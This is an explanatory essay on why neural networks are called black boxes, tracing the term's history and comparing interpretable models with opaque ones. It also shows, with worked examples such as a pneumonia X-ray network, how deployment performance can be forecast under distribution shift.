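# Why neural networks are called black boxes: predicting behaviour, interpreting parameters and explaining the choice of model

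## What a black box is, and three questions about a trained model

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they do not know or understand. The term was first used for sealed electrical equipment and now most often refers to neural networks, the kind of computer program behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. It is a slightly odd term for a neural network, since anyone who has the file can print out every number in it. But people do not understand those numbers. They may not know what the network will do with new inputs, what the numbers stand for, or why its designers gave it the form they did. A hospital about to rely on a network, an auditor who suspects that it treats some patients worse than others, and an engineer who wants to build a better one therefore need to know different things, and a method that helps one of them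 may do little for the others.

### How a neural network works

A neural network is a mathematical function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. The usual notation is ŷ = f(x; w), where x is the input, w stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network and ŷ is the output. For a medical image, x is a long list of pixel brightnesses, and ŷ might be the estimated probability that the patient has a certain disease.

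The function consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed "activation function". A common choice replaces negative sums by zero and leaves positive ones alone. That bend at zero is important: without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum of the inputs. Here is a complete network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output:

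h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ŷ = h₁ − 2h₂

If both inputs are 1, the middle units give 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If only one input is 1, they give 1 and 0, and the output is 1. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. So the network detects whether exactly one of its inputs is 1. Its architecture is the fixed plan that sets the number of units in each layer, the connections between them and the activation function. Its nine parameters are the four weights into the middle units (all 1 here), the constants of those units (0 and −1), the two weights into the output (1 and −2) and the output's constant (0). People often use "weights" to mean all the parameters, including the constants.

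Nobody would choose these numbers by hand in a network of useful size. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, a learning algorithm and the examples to learn from, but do not typically decide the final values of the weights. Training sets those values using a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Suppose the last weight in the little network starts at −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, the right answer is 0, and the loss is 1. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which is 2 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 2. The algorithm moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size (or "learning rate") of 0.1, the weight goes from −1 to −1 − 0.1 × 2 = −1.2, the output falls to 0.8 and the loss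 falls to 0.64. In a real step, the other eight parameters also move, each according to its own slope. Training repeats the step thousands or millions of times over many examples, and nobody decides what a unit in the middle should stand for.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, because a network with enough parameters can fit the training examples and still fail on anything else. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those. The practice is older than modern neural networks. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalled a project from his time as a consultant in the mid-1970s to predict Los Angeles ozone levels twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. The project used the first five years of records for fitting and the last two for testing. It failed because the final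 predictor raised too many false alarms. Testing on held-out examples estimates the generalization error, which is the average loss over an endless supply of new cases. In the standard definition, these cases come from the same source as the training data, but in real use they often don't.

Ordinary training does not set hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. People or search programs usually choose them by training several candidate models and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data, a process called model selection. The chosen model's score may be partly due to luck, so careful developers report its error on a separate set of examples that played no part in the choice.

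### From sealed equipment to statistical models

In the original black box problem, an engineer had a case with input and output terminals and had to work out what he could about its contents from the signals going in and coming out. Sometimes the case was a real one, such as a secret bomb-sight that had gone wrong, and somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) describes how the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s, who studied control and communication in both animals and machines, took the idea from electronic engineers and applied it to brains and other complex systems.

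In the 1961 revision of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, defined a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, though "we do not necessarily have any information of the structure" behind the operation. A white box is built to a known plan. Wiener also described how to imitate a black box with a set of white boxes. The experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into all of them, multiplies the output of each white box by the output of the black box, and averages the product over time. Each average shows how large a share that white box should have in the imitation. Combined in these shares, the white boxes come to behave like the black box, but Wiener noted that the two may differ vastly inside, so even a perfect copy of the behaviour does not reveal the mechanism.

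In Breiman's paper, which made the phrase "black box" familiar to statisticians, the box is nature. Input variables x go in, responses y come out, and natural processes inside connect them. A statistician may want to predict future responses or to learn how those processes work, and Breiman saw two cultures approaching these goals differently.

Members of the data modelling culture, to which he assigned 98% of statisticians, begin by assuming what is in the box. They might assume a linear regression, in which the response is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise:

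y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + ε

They estimate the coefficients b from data, check the fit, and treat the coefficients as facts about the world. In one of Breiman's examples, a study of faculty salaries at a university fitted such an equation with 25 measures of academic performance and one variable for gender, and people accepted the statistically significant gender coefficient as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that such conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and that they apply to nature's mechanism only if the model imitates it well, which few people had checked.

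The algorithmic culture includes 2% of statisticians, by his estimate, and many people in other fields. Its members leave the inside of the box unknown and look for any function of x that predicts y well, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. They judge the function by its accuracy on held-out data.

Breiman thought researchers could still learn about nature this way. He took records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, had an error of 17.4%, and its coefficients marked variables 7 and 11 as the most important. But a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than guessing that everyone survives. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown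 on randomly varied data, had an error of 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and either one alone gave an error of 14.3%, so the forest had identified the important variables better than the regression had, even though nobody could read it.

The example is small, and the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% comes to about eight patients. In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician Bradley Efron described an earlier analysis that had been repeated on many resampled versions of the data. Variable 12 or 17 came up as important 60% of the time and variable 19 almost as often, and Efron asked in what sense any of them was "important". *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) criticizes the division into two cultures for leaving out mechanistic models, which scientists derive from a theory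 of the process, and argues that hybrids of all three approaches are now practical.

Meanwhile the label "black box" had been shifting from nature to the model. Late in the paper, Breiman applied it to both, remarking that accurate prediction methods are also complex and unreadable, so that "we are facing two black boxes", nature's and the statistician's own. Other fields had already used the term for models. In control engineering, *Nonlinear Black-Box Modeling in System-Identification* (Sjoberg and colleagues, 1995) used "black-box" for a model structure flexible enough to describe almost any nonlinear behaviour, with neural networks among the examples. The term was neutral there, but among people who worked on neural networks it was a criticism. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) said that the networks appear as black boxes because nobody can explain their decisions.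 *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black-Boxes* (Benitez and colleagues, 1997) called this one of the major criticisms of neural networks and proposed to answer it by showing that a certain class of them is equivalent to a system of fuzzy if-then rules. The criticism continued after that proposal, and in present-day writing about AI "black box" nearly always refers to the model.

### Secret boxes and unreadable ones

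The phrase "black box" covers two situations that call for different remedies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Her main example of a proprietary one is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors but leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Publishing the calculation would let them find out. The secrecy also doesn't seem to protect any special accuracy, since a model of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts re-arrest equally well.

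Publishing a deep neural network, one that has many layers, changes much less. If its owner releases the code and every weight, a reader can reproduce any output exactly, step by step, and still be unable to give a useful explanation of why the network produced it. One reason, according to Zednik, is that the parameters interact nonlinearly, so knowing each value does not make it practical to follow how they jointly transform an input. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* groups deep learning with random forests and large Bayesian models, all of which run as big programs that users cannot see into, and adds that even logistic regression is hard to understand once it has several predictors.

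A network can be closed in both ways, as when a company lets customers send queries and see answers but shows them nothing else. If the company then releases the weights, outsiders can start to experiment on the inside of the network, but they still cannot tell how it came to be as it is unless the company also describes the training data and the designs it tried and dropped. The harder part of the difficulty would remain even if nothing were secret.

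### Three questions about an X-ray network

Suppose a hospital has trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 100,000 of its own images, each labelled by a radiologist. The network has twenty million weights and classifies 90% of held-out images correctly, and anyone can inspect it. A second hospital wants to use it.

**What will it do at the second hospital?** The 90% is an estimate for images like those of the first hospital. The second may have other machines and other patients. An answer to this question is a forecast of how many of every hundred pneumonia cases the network will catch there, given as a range, at a stated rate of false alarms. The second hospital can test the forecast on its own X-rays, using diagnoses that doctors have confirmed by other means. The statistician David Cox anticipated this difficulty in his reply to Breiman. He accepted that a purely empirical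 black box may be the better choice when the new cases closely resemble the old. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions, and he argued that these become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

**What do its learned weights represent?** A single weight, say 0.037 on some connection in the ninth layer, has no evident meaning. Zednik notes that many deep networks form representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual parameters, so an answer will usually concern a larger part of the network. For example, a certain group of units might respond to fluid at the base of the lung and push the output towards pneumonia. Such a claim has to pass an experimental test, because it is easy to come up with descriptions that a radiologist would find plausible. If researchers disable those units, the network should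 start to miss the cases with fluid and go on reading the others much as before.

**Why this architecture and not another?** People who ask this may want to know why the developers chose the design. The answer is then a history of which candidates they trained, how each scored, what computing resources they had, and perhaps how they simply adopted a design that had done well on photographs. Or people may want to know why the design works, which calls for an explanation that can be tested. For example, many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, on the reasoning that a patch of infected lung looks much the same wherever it lies. If that is why the design succeeds, a network without shared weights should do worse after equally careful training on the same images, and the gap should be largest when there are few images.

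The second hospital can answer the first question, without answering the other two, by running the network on two thousand of its own images and counting the errors. The count doesn't show how the network works inside because, as Wiener's imitation boxes illustrate, different mechanisms can produce similar results. When Breiman trained one small network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

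A correct answer about the weights may not settle how the network will perform. Suppose researchers find a group of units that responds to a small metal marker. Technicians at the first hospital put the marker on films from the emergency ward, where pneumonia is common, so it helped the network score well. The finding is a good reason to worry about the second hospital, where technicians may use no marker or put it on other patients. Counting errors at the first hospital would not have revealed this risk. But researchers still have to test the network at the second hospital to learn how far its accuracy will drop, because that depends on how heavily the output relies on the marker compared with the lungs, and on who the patients there are.

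The reasoning behind shared weights doesn't help with either matter. It applies equally to a network that relies on the marker and to one that has never seen a marker, because both have the same architecture and differ only in the weights they learned. A full account of this network would not show whether some other design could have read the same X-rays better. The developers would have to train the other design and compare the two.

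## In what sense a model is opaque, and whether a readable one would do

Opacity is relative to a person, so the same model can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, by which a computing system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be whatever the person could cite to explain an output. An engineer might cite patterns of activity among the units, while a patient is more likely to cite facts such as her age or a shadow on her lung.

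### How to diagnose opacity

A diagnosis can go in four steps:

1. Name the person, and what he or she has to do or decide.
2. Write down the question that this person needs to answer, and what would count as an answer.
3. Find out what keeps the answer from the person: secrecy, lack of training, or the complexity of the model.
4. If it is complexity, find out whether the person cannot follow the whole calculation, cannot tell what its parts mean, or does not understand the training that produced it.

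Zednik's example is a program that estimates a bank's risk in lending to each applicant. The teller entering the data needs to know that a date of birth goes in as year, month, day. The employee deciding on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against her, and a regulator has to find out whether a foreign place of birth raises the estimated risk. If it does, an engineer has to find the variables inside the program that produce this effect and change them.

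Of these people, only the engineer has to look inside the program. Zednik, following David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science, sorts their needs into four kinds of question: what the system computes, why that computation suits its surroundings, how it gets from input to output, and where in the hardware it does so. The applicant and the regulator are asking why, and the answer lies in how the program's outputs relate to facts about people.

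The third step draws on Jenna Burrell's 2016 work, which identified three sources of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists them as scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Each needs its own remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and someone can explain a formula to an applicant who cannot read it, but neither helps much with the scale and complexity of a large network.

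Kathleen Creel distinguishes levels of the computation rather than causes of opacity. In Doboszewski and Elder's summary, a person may know how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, or how the program ran on a particular occasion, with its hardware and input data. Suppose the teller enters a date of birth with the day first and the program returns an absurd risk estimate. Experts on the algorithm and the code would find nothing wrong with either, because the mistake was in the data entered for that run.

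The three accounts are compatible. A bank can use Burrell's list to choose a remedy, and an investigator can use Creel's to decide where to look. Zednik adds that the inquiry can stop once a person knows what their role requires, because the system is then transparent enough for them. Accounts differ more over what counts as opacity. Burrell includes a lay reader's lack of training as a source of it, while Doboszewski and Elder set such cases aside and study only the complexity that affects all users equally.

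### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

When a model is opaque because it is complex, a person may still be able to follow it in one respect but not in another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton notes that human capacities limit the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. The definition is harder to apply to decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty levels deep can contain more than a million questions, but any one case passes through only twenty of them. A doctor could check the prediction for one patient in a few minutes but could not work through the whole tree in a reasonable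 time.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a decision tree might be whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. A weight in a linear model seems to show how strongly an input goes with the output, but Lipton warns that such weights can change with the choice of inputs, citing flu vaccination as an example. In an invented population of 1,000 old people, 800 have had the vaccine and 160 of them catch flu, as do 60 of the other 200. Of 1,000 young people, 200 have had the vaccine and 4 of them catch flu, as do 40 of the other 800. Overall, 164 per 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 100 per 1,000 unvaccinated people, so a linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a weight of +6.4 percentage points. Adding an input for age group changes the weight to −6.5 points, because within each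 age group the vaccinated catch flu less often. Both models fit the data correctly, but someone who read the first weight as an effect would conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Algorithmic transparency is an understanding of the training procedure, for example a proof that it converges to a unique solution. Take the model ŷ = wx and two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 3. The total squared error is

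(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13,

a parabola whose single lowest point is at w = 1.6. Sufficiently small steps downhill lead there from any starting value. With more inputs the parabola becomes a bowl, which still has one lowest point unless some inputs are redundant or the examples are too few. Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Even the nine-parameter network that detects whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1 has no unique solution, since exchanging its two middle units, along with their weights, leaves every output the same. For deep networks, Lipton wrote, nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. This is learning opacity, and it can persist even where people understand a good deal about the trained model.

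The same model can do well at one level and badly at another:

| Model | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model, 5 inputs | Yes: under a minute per case | Yes, if the inputs are meaningful, but each weight depends on which other inputs are present | Yes for the weights, less so for the choice of the five inputs |
| Linear model, 5,000 inputs | No: about 14 hours per case | Only if the inputs are meaningful | Yes, given enough examples or a suitable penalty on large weights |
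| Decision tree, 20 levels deep | One case, yes; the whole tree, no | Yes: each split is a plain question | Partly: the growing rule is simple, but slightly different data can give a different tree |
| Random forest, 100 trees | No | Partly: the splits are readable, the combined vote is not | Partly: the recipe is simple, but every run grows different trees |
| Network with 9 parameters | Yes: under a minute per case | Mostly: one unit adds the inputs, the other detects when both are 1 | No |
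| Large language model, 100 billion weights | No: over 30,000 years per word | No, for nearly all single weights | No |

The times are based on the assumptions that a person needs ten seconds for each multiplication and that a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, uses every weight once for each word it produces.

Lipton claimed that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The table supports him, since the linear model with 5,000 inputs is algorithmically transparent but nobody can work through it, and the nine-parameter network is far easier to follow. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction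 when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

A subtler problem with sparse models is that many different ones can fit the data almost equally well. Breiman considered a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such sets, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. The resulting equations can differ entirely in which variables appear to matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. A reader who understands one of these equations perfectly may not know that the others exist.

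People who work with readable models accept Lipton's point about size in practice. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods and labelled each by the main sense in which it is interpretable. They labelled decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and methods such as nearest neighbours, which classify a case by the most similar known cases, as algorithmically transparent. They limited ordinary trees to six levels, or at most 63 questions, because deeper trees tend to have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

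Still, the reputation of linear models has some basis, because a linear model is easier to read than a network of the same size with the same inputs. In the linear model, raising an input by one always changes the output by that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. In the nine-parameter network, raising the first input from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if the second input is 0, and subtracts 1 if it is 1. A reader of the network has to keep track of such combinations, and their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. The linear model's advantage shrinks when it needs complicated inputs to match the network's accuracy. In work on medical records, Lipton and colleagues found that linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks, which process a series of measurements in order, only with inputs so heavily engineered that the models lost their decomposability.

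### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Scientists usually use a model to understand something else, such as a disease or a city. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to this understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She thinks the model's complexity is less of an obstacle than people suppose.

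She begins with a model whose every step anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but it could not explain why any actual city was divided until researchers had evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Limited evidence came about twenty years later. Knowing more about the program that moves the coins would not have helped explain a real city's segregation. For the same reason, a climate scientist whose model computes factorials does not need to know which of two standard methods the computer uses.

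Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for white patients, on whose skin it was mainly trained.

Another network, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients. Researchers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. The results show that past records can be used to predict schizophrenia, for example, but they don't explain why anybody develops it. The network also did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that, because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, a record of the test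 does little to distinguish one patient from another. If so, the network's predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests and are only weakly linked to the causes of disease.

The last network guessed sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a heterosexual man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. For women, it was right 83% of the time. Its developers said the result supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network does not help us understand where sexual orientation comes from. She argues that opacity cannot explain why the three networks differ in how much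 they help us understand, since all three are equally opaque.

She answers two objections herself. The first is that some networks, such as those that read handwritten digits, may have nothing to explain. She replies that their opacity is not the reason. The second is that once the link is secure, the new evidence seems to do all the explaining and the model has no role. She replies that Schelling's board would still show why people with those preferences end up apart. Doboszewski and Elder agree with her that a model should not be judged in isolation, but they doubt that all models represent something. In their view, an algorithm that turns telescope data into a picture is better seen as a tool for drawing inferences.

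A more serious difficulty is that opacity can itself cause link uncertainty. Medical knowledge connects the look of a mole to cancer, but it does not show that this network uses the mole and not, say, a ruler that doctors lay beside suspicious ones. To rule that out, somebody has to find out what the network relies on. Sullivan accepts much of this. She says that understanding fails if people know only a model's inputs and outputs, and she recommends saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, to catch networks that recognize a wolf by the snow behind it. Lipton had warned, however, that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. So her comparison shows that scientists can do without the details of twenty million weights, but they still need to know, with some reliability, which features the network uses.

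### Choosing a readable model instead

A developer who cannot get that knowledge from a black box might use a model that people can read instead. People have long disputed whether this reduces accuracy. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability. In the late 1970s, he had studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and presented a large tree to the state's judges. One of its splits separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman did not comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

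Breiman gave single decision trees a B for prediction and random forests an A+. He compared the two on held-out examples from ten data sets. On 699 breast cancer cases, the forest had an error of 2.9% and the single tree 5.9%. On 5,000 images of letters, the errors were 3.4% and 12.4%. He gave forests an F for interpretability, because following the votes of 100 trees is "a Herculean task". Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict, and that it is soundest to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the reasons. In his view, the goal of an analysis is accurate information about the world, and a readable model is only one way of getting it.

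The comparison between forests and single trees is fair, but it covers only one kind of readable model, and the size of the gap in error depended on the data. On a set of 768 diabetes cases, the forest's error was 24.2% and the single tree's was 25.3%, a difference too small for most hospitals to notice.

Rudin holds that the conflict is largely a myth for data with meaningful inputs, and that interpretable models should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high. She uses the Rashomon effect to argue against Breiman's conclusion. If many different models have similarly low error, she argues, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple enough to read, and developers should look for it.

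Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. An explanation that agrees with the black box in nine cases out of ten is wrong in the tenth, and one that agreed in every case would make the black box unnecessary. The news organization ProPublica, for example, fitted its own model to scores from COMPAS, a program courts use to predict re-arrest, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Rudin objected that a model can reproduce the scores without using the same factors, so the finding about ProPublica's model may not hold for COMPAS. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed one of the best-known explanation methods, concede part of this in a passage that Demichelis quotes, where they say that often no explanation can be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

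*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, points out that machine learning developed on tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, a single error may be too many. Their example of a bad choice is from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model. They doubt that such decisions ever require a black box, and complain that most people never try to build an interpretable model. Doboszewski and Elder note, though, that building an interpretable model of equal accuracy takes a good deal of specialist knowledge and labour.

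Since Breiman's time the readable models have improved. A leading one is the explainable boosting machine, a form of additive model. In its basic form, it predicts from a sum of curves,

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ),

with one learned curve for each input. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how the predicted risk rises and falls, which a linear model would reduce to one straight line. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that these machines compete with random forests and with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. That comparison comes from the toolkit that supplies the machines, so it is not a disinterested test.

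*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets using macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. XGBoost scored best on six. The better of two traditional readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, came within 0.03 of XGBoost on three data sets, but on the hardest it scored 0.448 against 0.638. A new network designed to be readable scored 0.634 there. It beat XGBoost by 0.002 on one data set and trailed it by between 0.004 and 0.064 on the others. Its scores were almost identical to those of an ordinary neural network on every data set, so making it readable hardly reduced performance compared with that kind of black box. However, the network's designers ran the tests themselves, and they also classified it as fully interpretable. It relies on features that a second network extracts from the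 hidden units, and a reader understands the predictions only if the descriptions of those features are right.

The comparison by Billa and colleagues is larger and does not favour a method of their own. It covers 216 real data sets, all tables of numbers and categories. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines came first, narrowly ahead of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. For sorting cases into two classes, the boosting machines were slightly ahead and most of the other methods performed similarly. Greater readability did take more computing time. A method that searches for the smallest adequate tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary way of growing one, though its trees were much smaller and almost as accurate. The study included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy they would have added. It cites earlier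 work by Kruschel and colleagues, who compared additive models with others and found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

On tables, a developer should expect a good readable model to lose little accuracy, and sometimes none, compared with a black box, and can measure the loss by training both. Researchers are also making newer kinds of black box readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that estimates the curves of an additive model for a new table in a single pass. The results on tables are much weaker evidence about images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing by itself and a model has to build its own features. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields in which interpretable models could replace black boxes, but nobody has a readable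 model that can do the work of a large language model.

When a readable model is still less accurate than an opaque one, someone bears the consequences of its extra mistakes. In Breiman's breast cancer data, choosing the single tree would mean 30 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Lipton warned that doctors' wish for transparent models might conflict with the longer-term aim of better health care, and argued that people should give up predictive power only for a good reason.

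### Demonstrated reliability instead of understanding

Some philosophers think that a good enough record makes understanding unnecessary. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed computational reliabilism, at first for computer simulations. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, none of which would require anybody to know what a network's weights mean. For a network that detects pneumonia, the four would roughly be checks that the software works as intended and agrees with confirmed diagnoses, tests of whether its results survive small changes in the set-up, a history of successes and failures in similar uses, and the judgement of experts who built and examined it.

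Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma applied the argument to medical AI in 2021, and Durán restated it for algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025). Doctors already rely on instruments and drugs whose workings they cannot explain. But Durán and Jongsma also hold that being justified in believing a result is not enough to justify a doctor in acting on it, because the right treatment depends on more than the diagnosis.

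Maya Krishnan reached a similar position by a different argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, summarize her complaint that words like "interpretability" are too imprecise to define the problems people use them for. She also argued that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination. People who want a program that doesn't discriminate can test and correct it, and may never need to interpret it. They overlook other solutions when they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem.

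Astronomy offers an example of such a justification. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio dishes around the world to take pictures of black holes, but its data are so sparse that many different pictures would fit them. The astronomers therefore ran several imaging methods with many settings. They trust the ring in the pictures of the black hole in the galaxy M87 because it appeared consistently, but the positions of the bright spots on it varied between methods, so they treat those positions as artefacts. Doboszewski and Elder argue that an opaque network could be used alongside these methods and its results judged in the same way. It has little need to be interpretable where independent methods check its results.

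They are less confident where the checks are not independent. To interpret pictures of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, astronomers use simulations of hot gas, and no simulation has met all eleven observational constraints. Nobody knows for sure which assumption is wrong. A network trained on these simulations would reproduce their errors, and it could pass any number of tests on further simulated data without revealing them.

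Even tests on real data can mislead, as a well-known medical case shows. Lipton describes a model, reported by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave those with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was correct for the hospital's records, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, these patients would have received less treatment, and the prediction would have become false. No test on held-out records could have exposed this, since the records all predated the model's use. A doctor who could read the model would have seen that it treated asthma as lowering the risk, and objected.

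Reliability also serves some people better than others. It may be all that a bank needs from its lending program, because the bank gains or loses over thousands of loans. But a rejected applicant who learns that the program is right 95% of the time still cannot tell whether she is among the other 5%, or which entry in her file to dispute. Doboszewski and Elder defend opaque methods in astronomy, but they think there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal justice, where people may have a right to know the reasons for a decision about them.

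## Predicting how a model will perform in deployment

You can forecast how well a model will perform without understanding how it works. The basic method is to run it on held-out data, count the errors, and assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. The error count follows simple statistics, and most bad forecasts occur because future cases differ from the test cases.

### What a held-out score measures

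Suppose a pneumonia network classifies 92% of 2,000 held-out X-rays correctly. Another 2,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error shows how different it is likely to be:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.92 × 0.08/2,000) ≈ 0.006

The measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Here, 1.96 standard errors is 1.2 percentage points, so the hospital can expect an accuracy between 90.8% and 93.2% on images of this kind. To halve the margin, it would need four times as many images.

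The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 2,000 images came from only 500 patients, with four nearly identical images each, they would hold little more information than 500 images, and the margin would be closer to 2.4 points.

A test can also measure accuracy precisely but give only a rough estimate of what doctors care about most, the share of pneumonia cases the network detects. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 images show pneumonia, and the network detects 80 of them and raises 140 false alarms among the other 1,900. Its accuracy is 92%, although a program that called everyone healthy would score 95%. Its detection rate is 80%, but that estimate is based on only 100 cases, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

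Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where 30% of the images show pneumonia, a network with the same catch rate and the same rate of false alarms would be right 89% of the time, but 82% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 36% at the first hospital. Anyone who knows how common pneumonia is at the second hospital can calculate these figures from the first hospital's results, as long as the network recognizes the disease equally well there.

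A held-out test can't check whether the data in deployment will come from the same distribution as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe held-out testing as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from that distribution. The contract does not cover data from other distributions. Researchers call a difference between the distributions of the test data and the deployment data a distribution shift.

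### Two models with the same score

Suppose two networks that detect pneumonia are tested on 2,000 images from one hospital, half of which show the disease. One network relies on a metal marker that technicians place on some films. At this hospital, the presence or absence of the marker matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. The other network relies on a sign in the lung that matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at every hospital. Each network gets about 1,800 images right. Testing them on another 20,000 images from the same hospital would measure their accuracy there more precisely, but it would not distinguish them.

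At other hospitals, the marker matches the diagnosis 50% of the time, so the first network scores 50% there, while the second still scores 90%. A test on 100 confirmed cases from a new hospital is enough to show this difference, because the margins of error are about 10 percentage points for the first network and 6 for the second.

Comparing the two networks' outputs can warn staff of a problem before they have any confirmed diagnoses. If the marker and the lung sign go wrong independently, the networks agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). They therefore disagree on 18% of the test images, which already shows that they are not interchangeable. At the new hospital, they disagree on half. This increase is a reason for staff to stop and check, although it doesn't show which network is at fault.

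### Cues that fail outside the test

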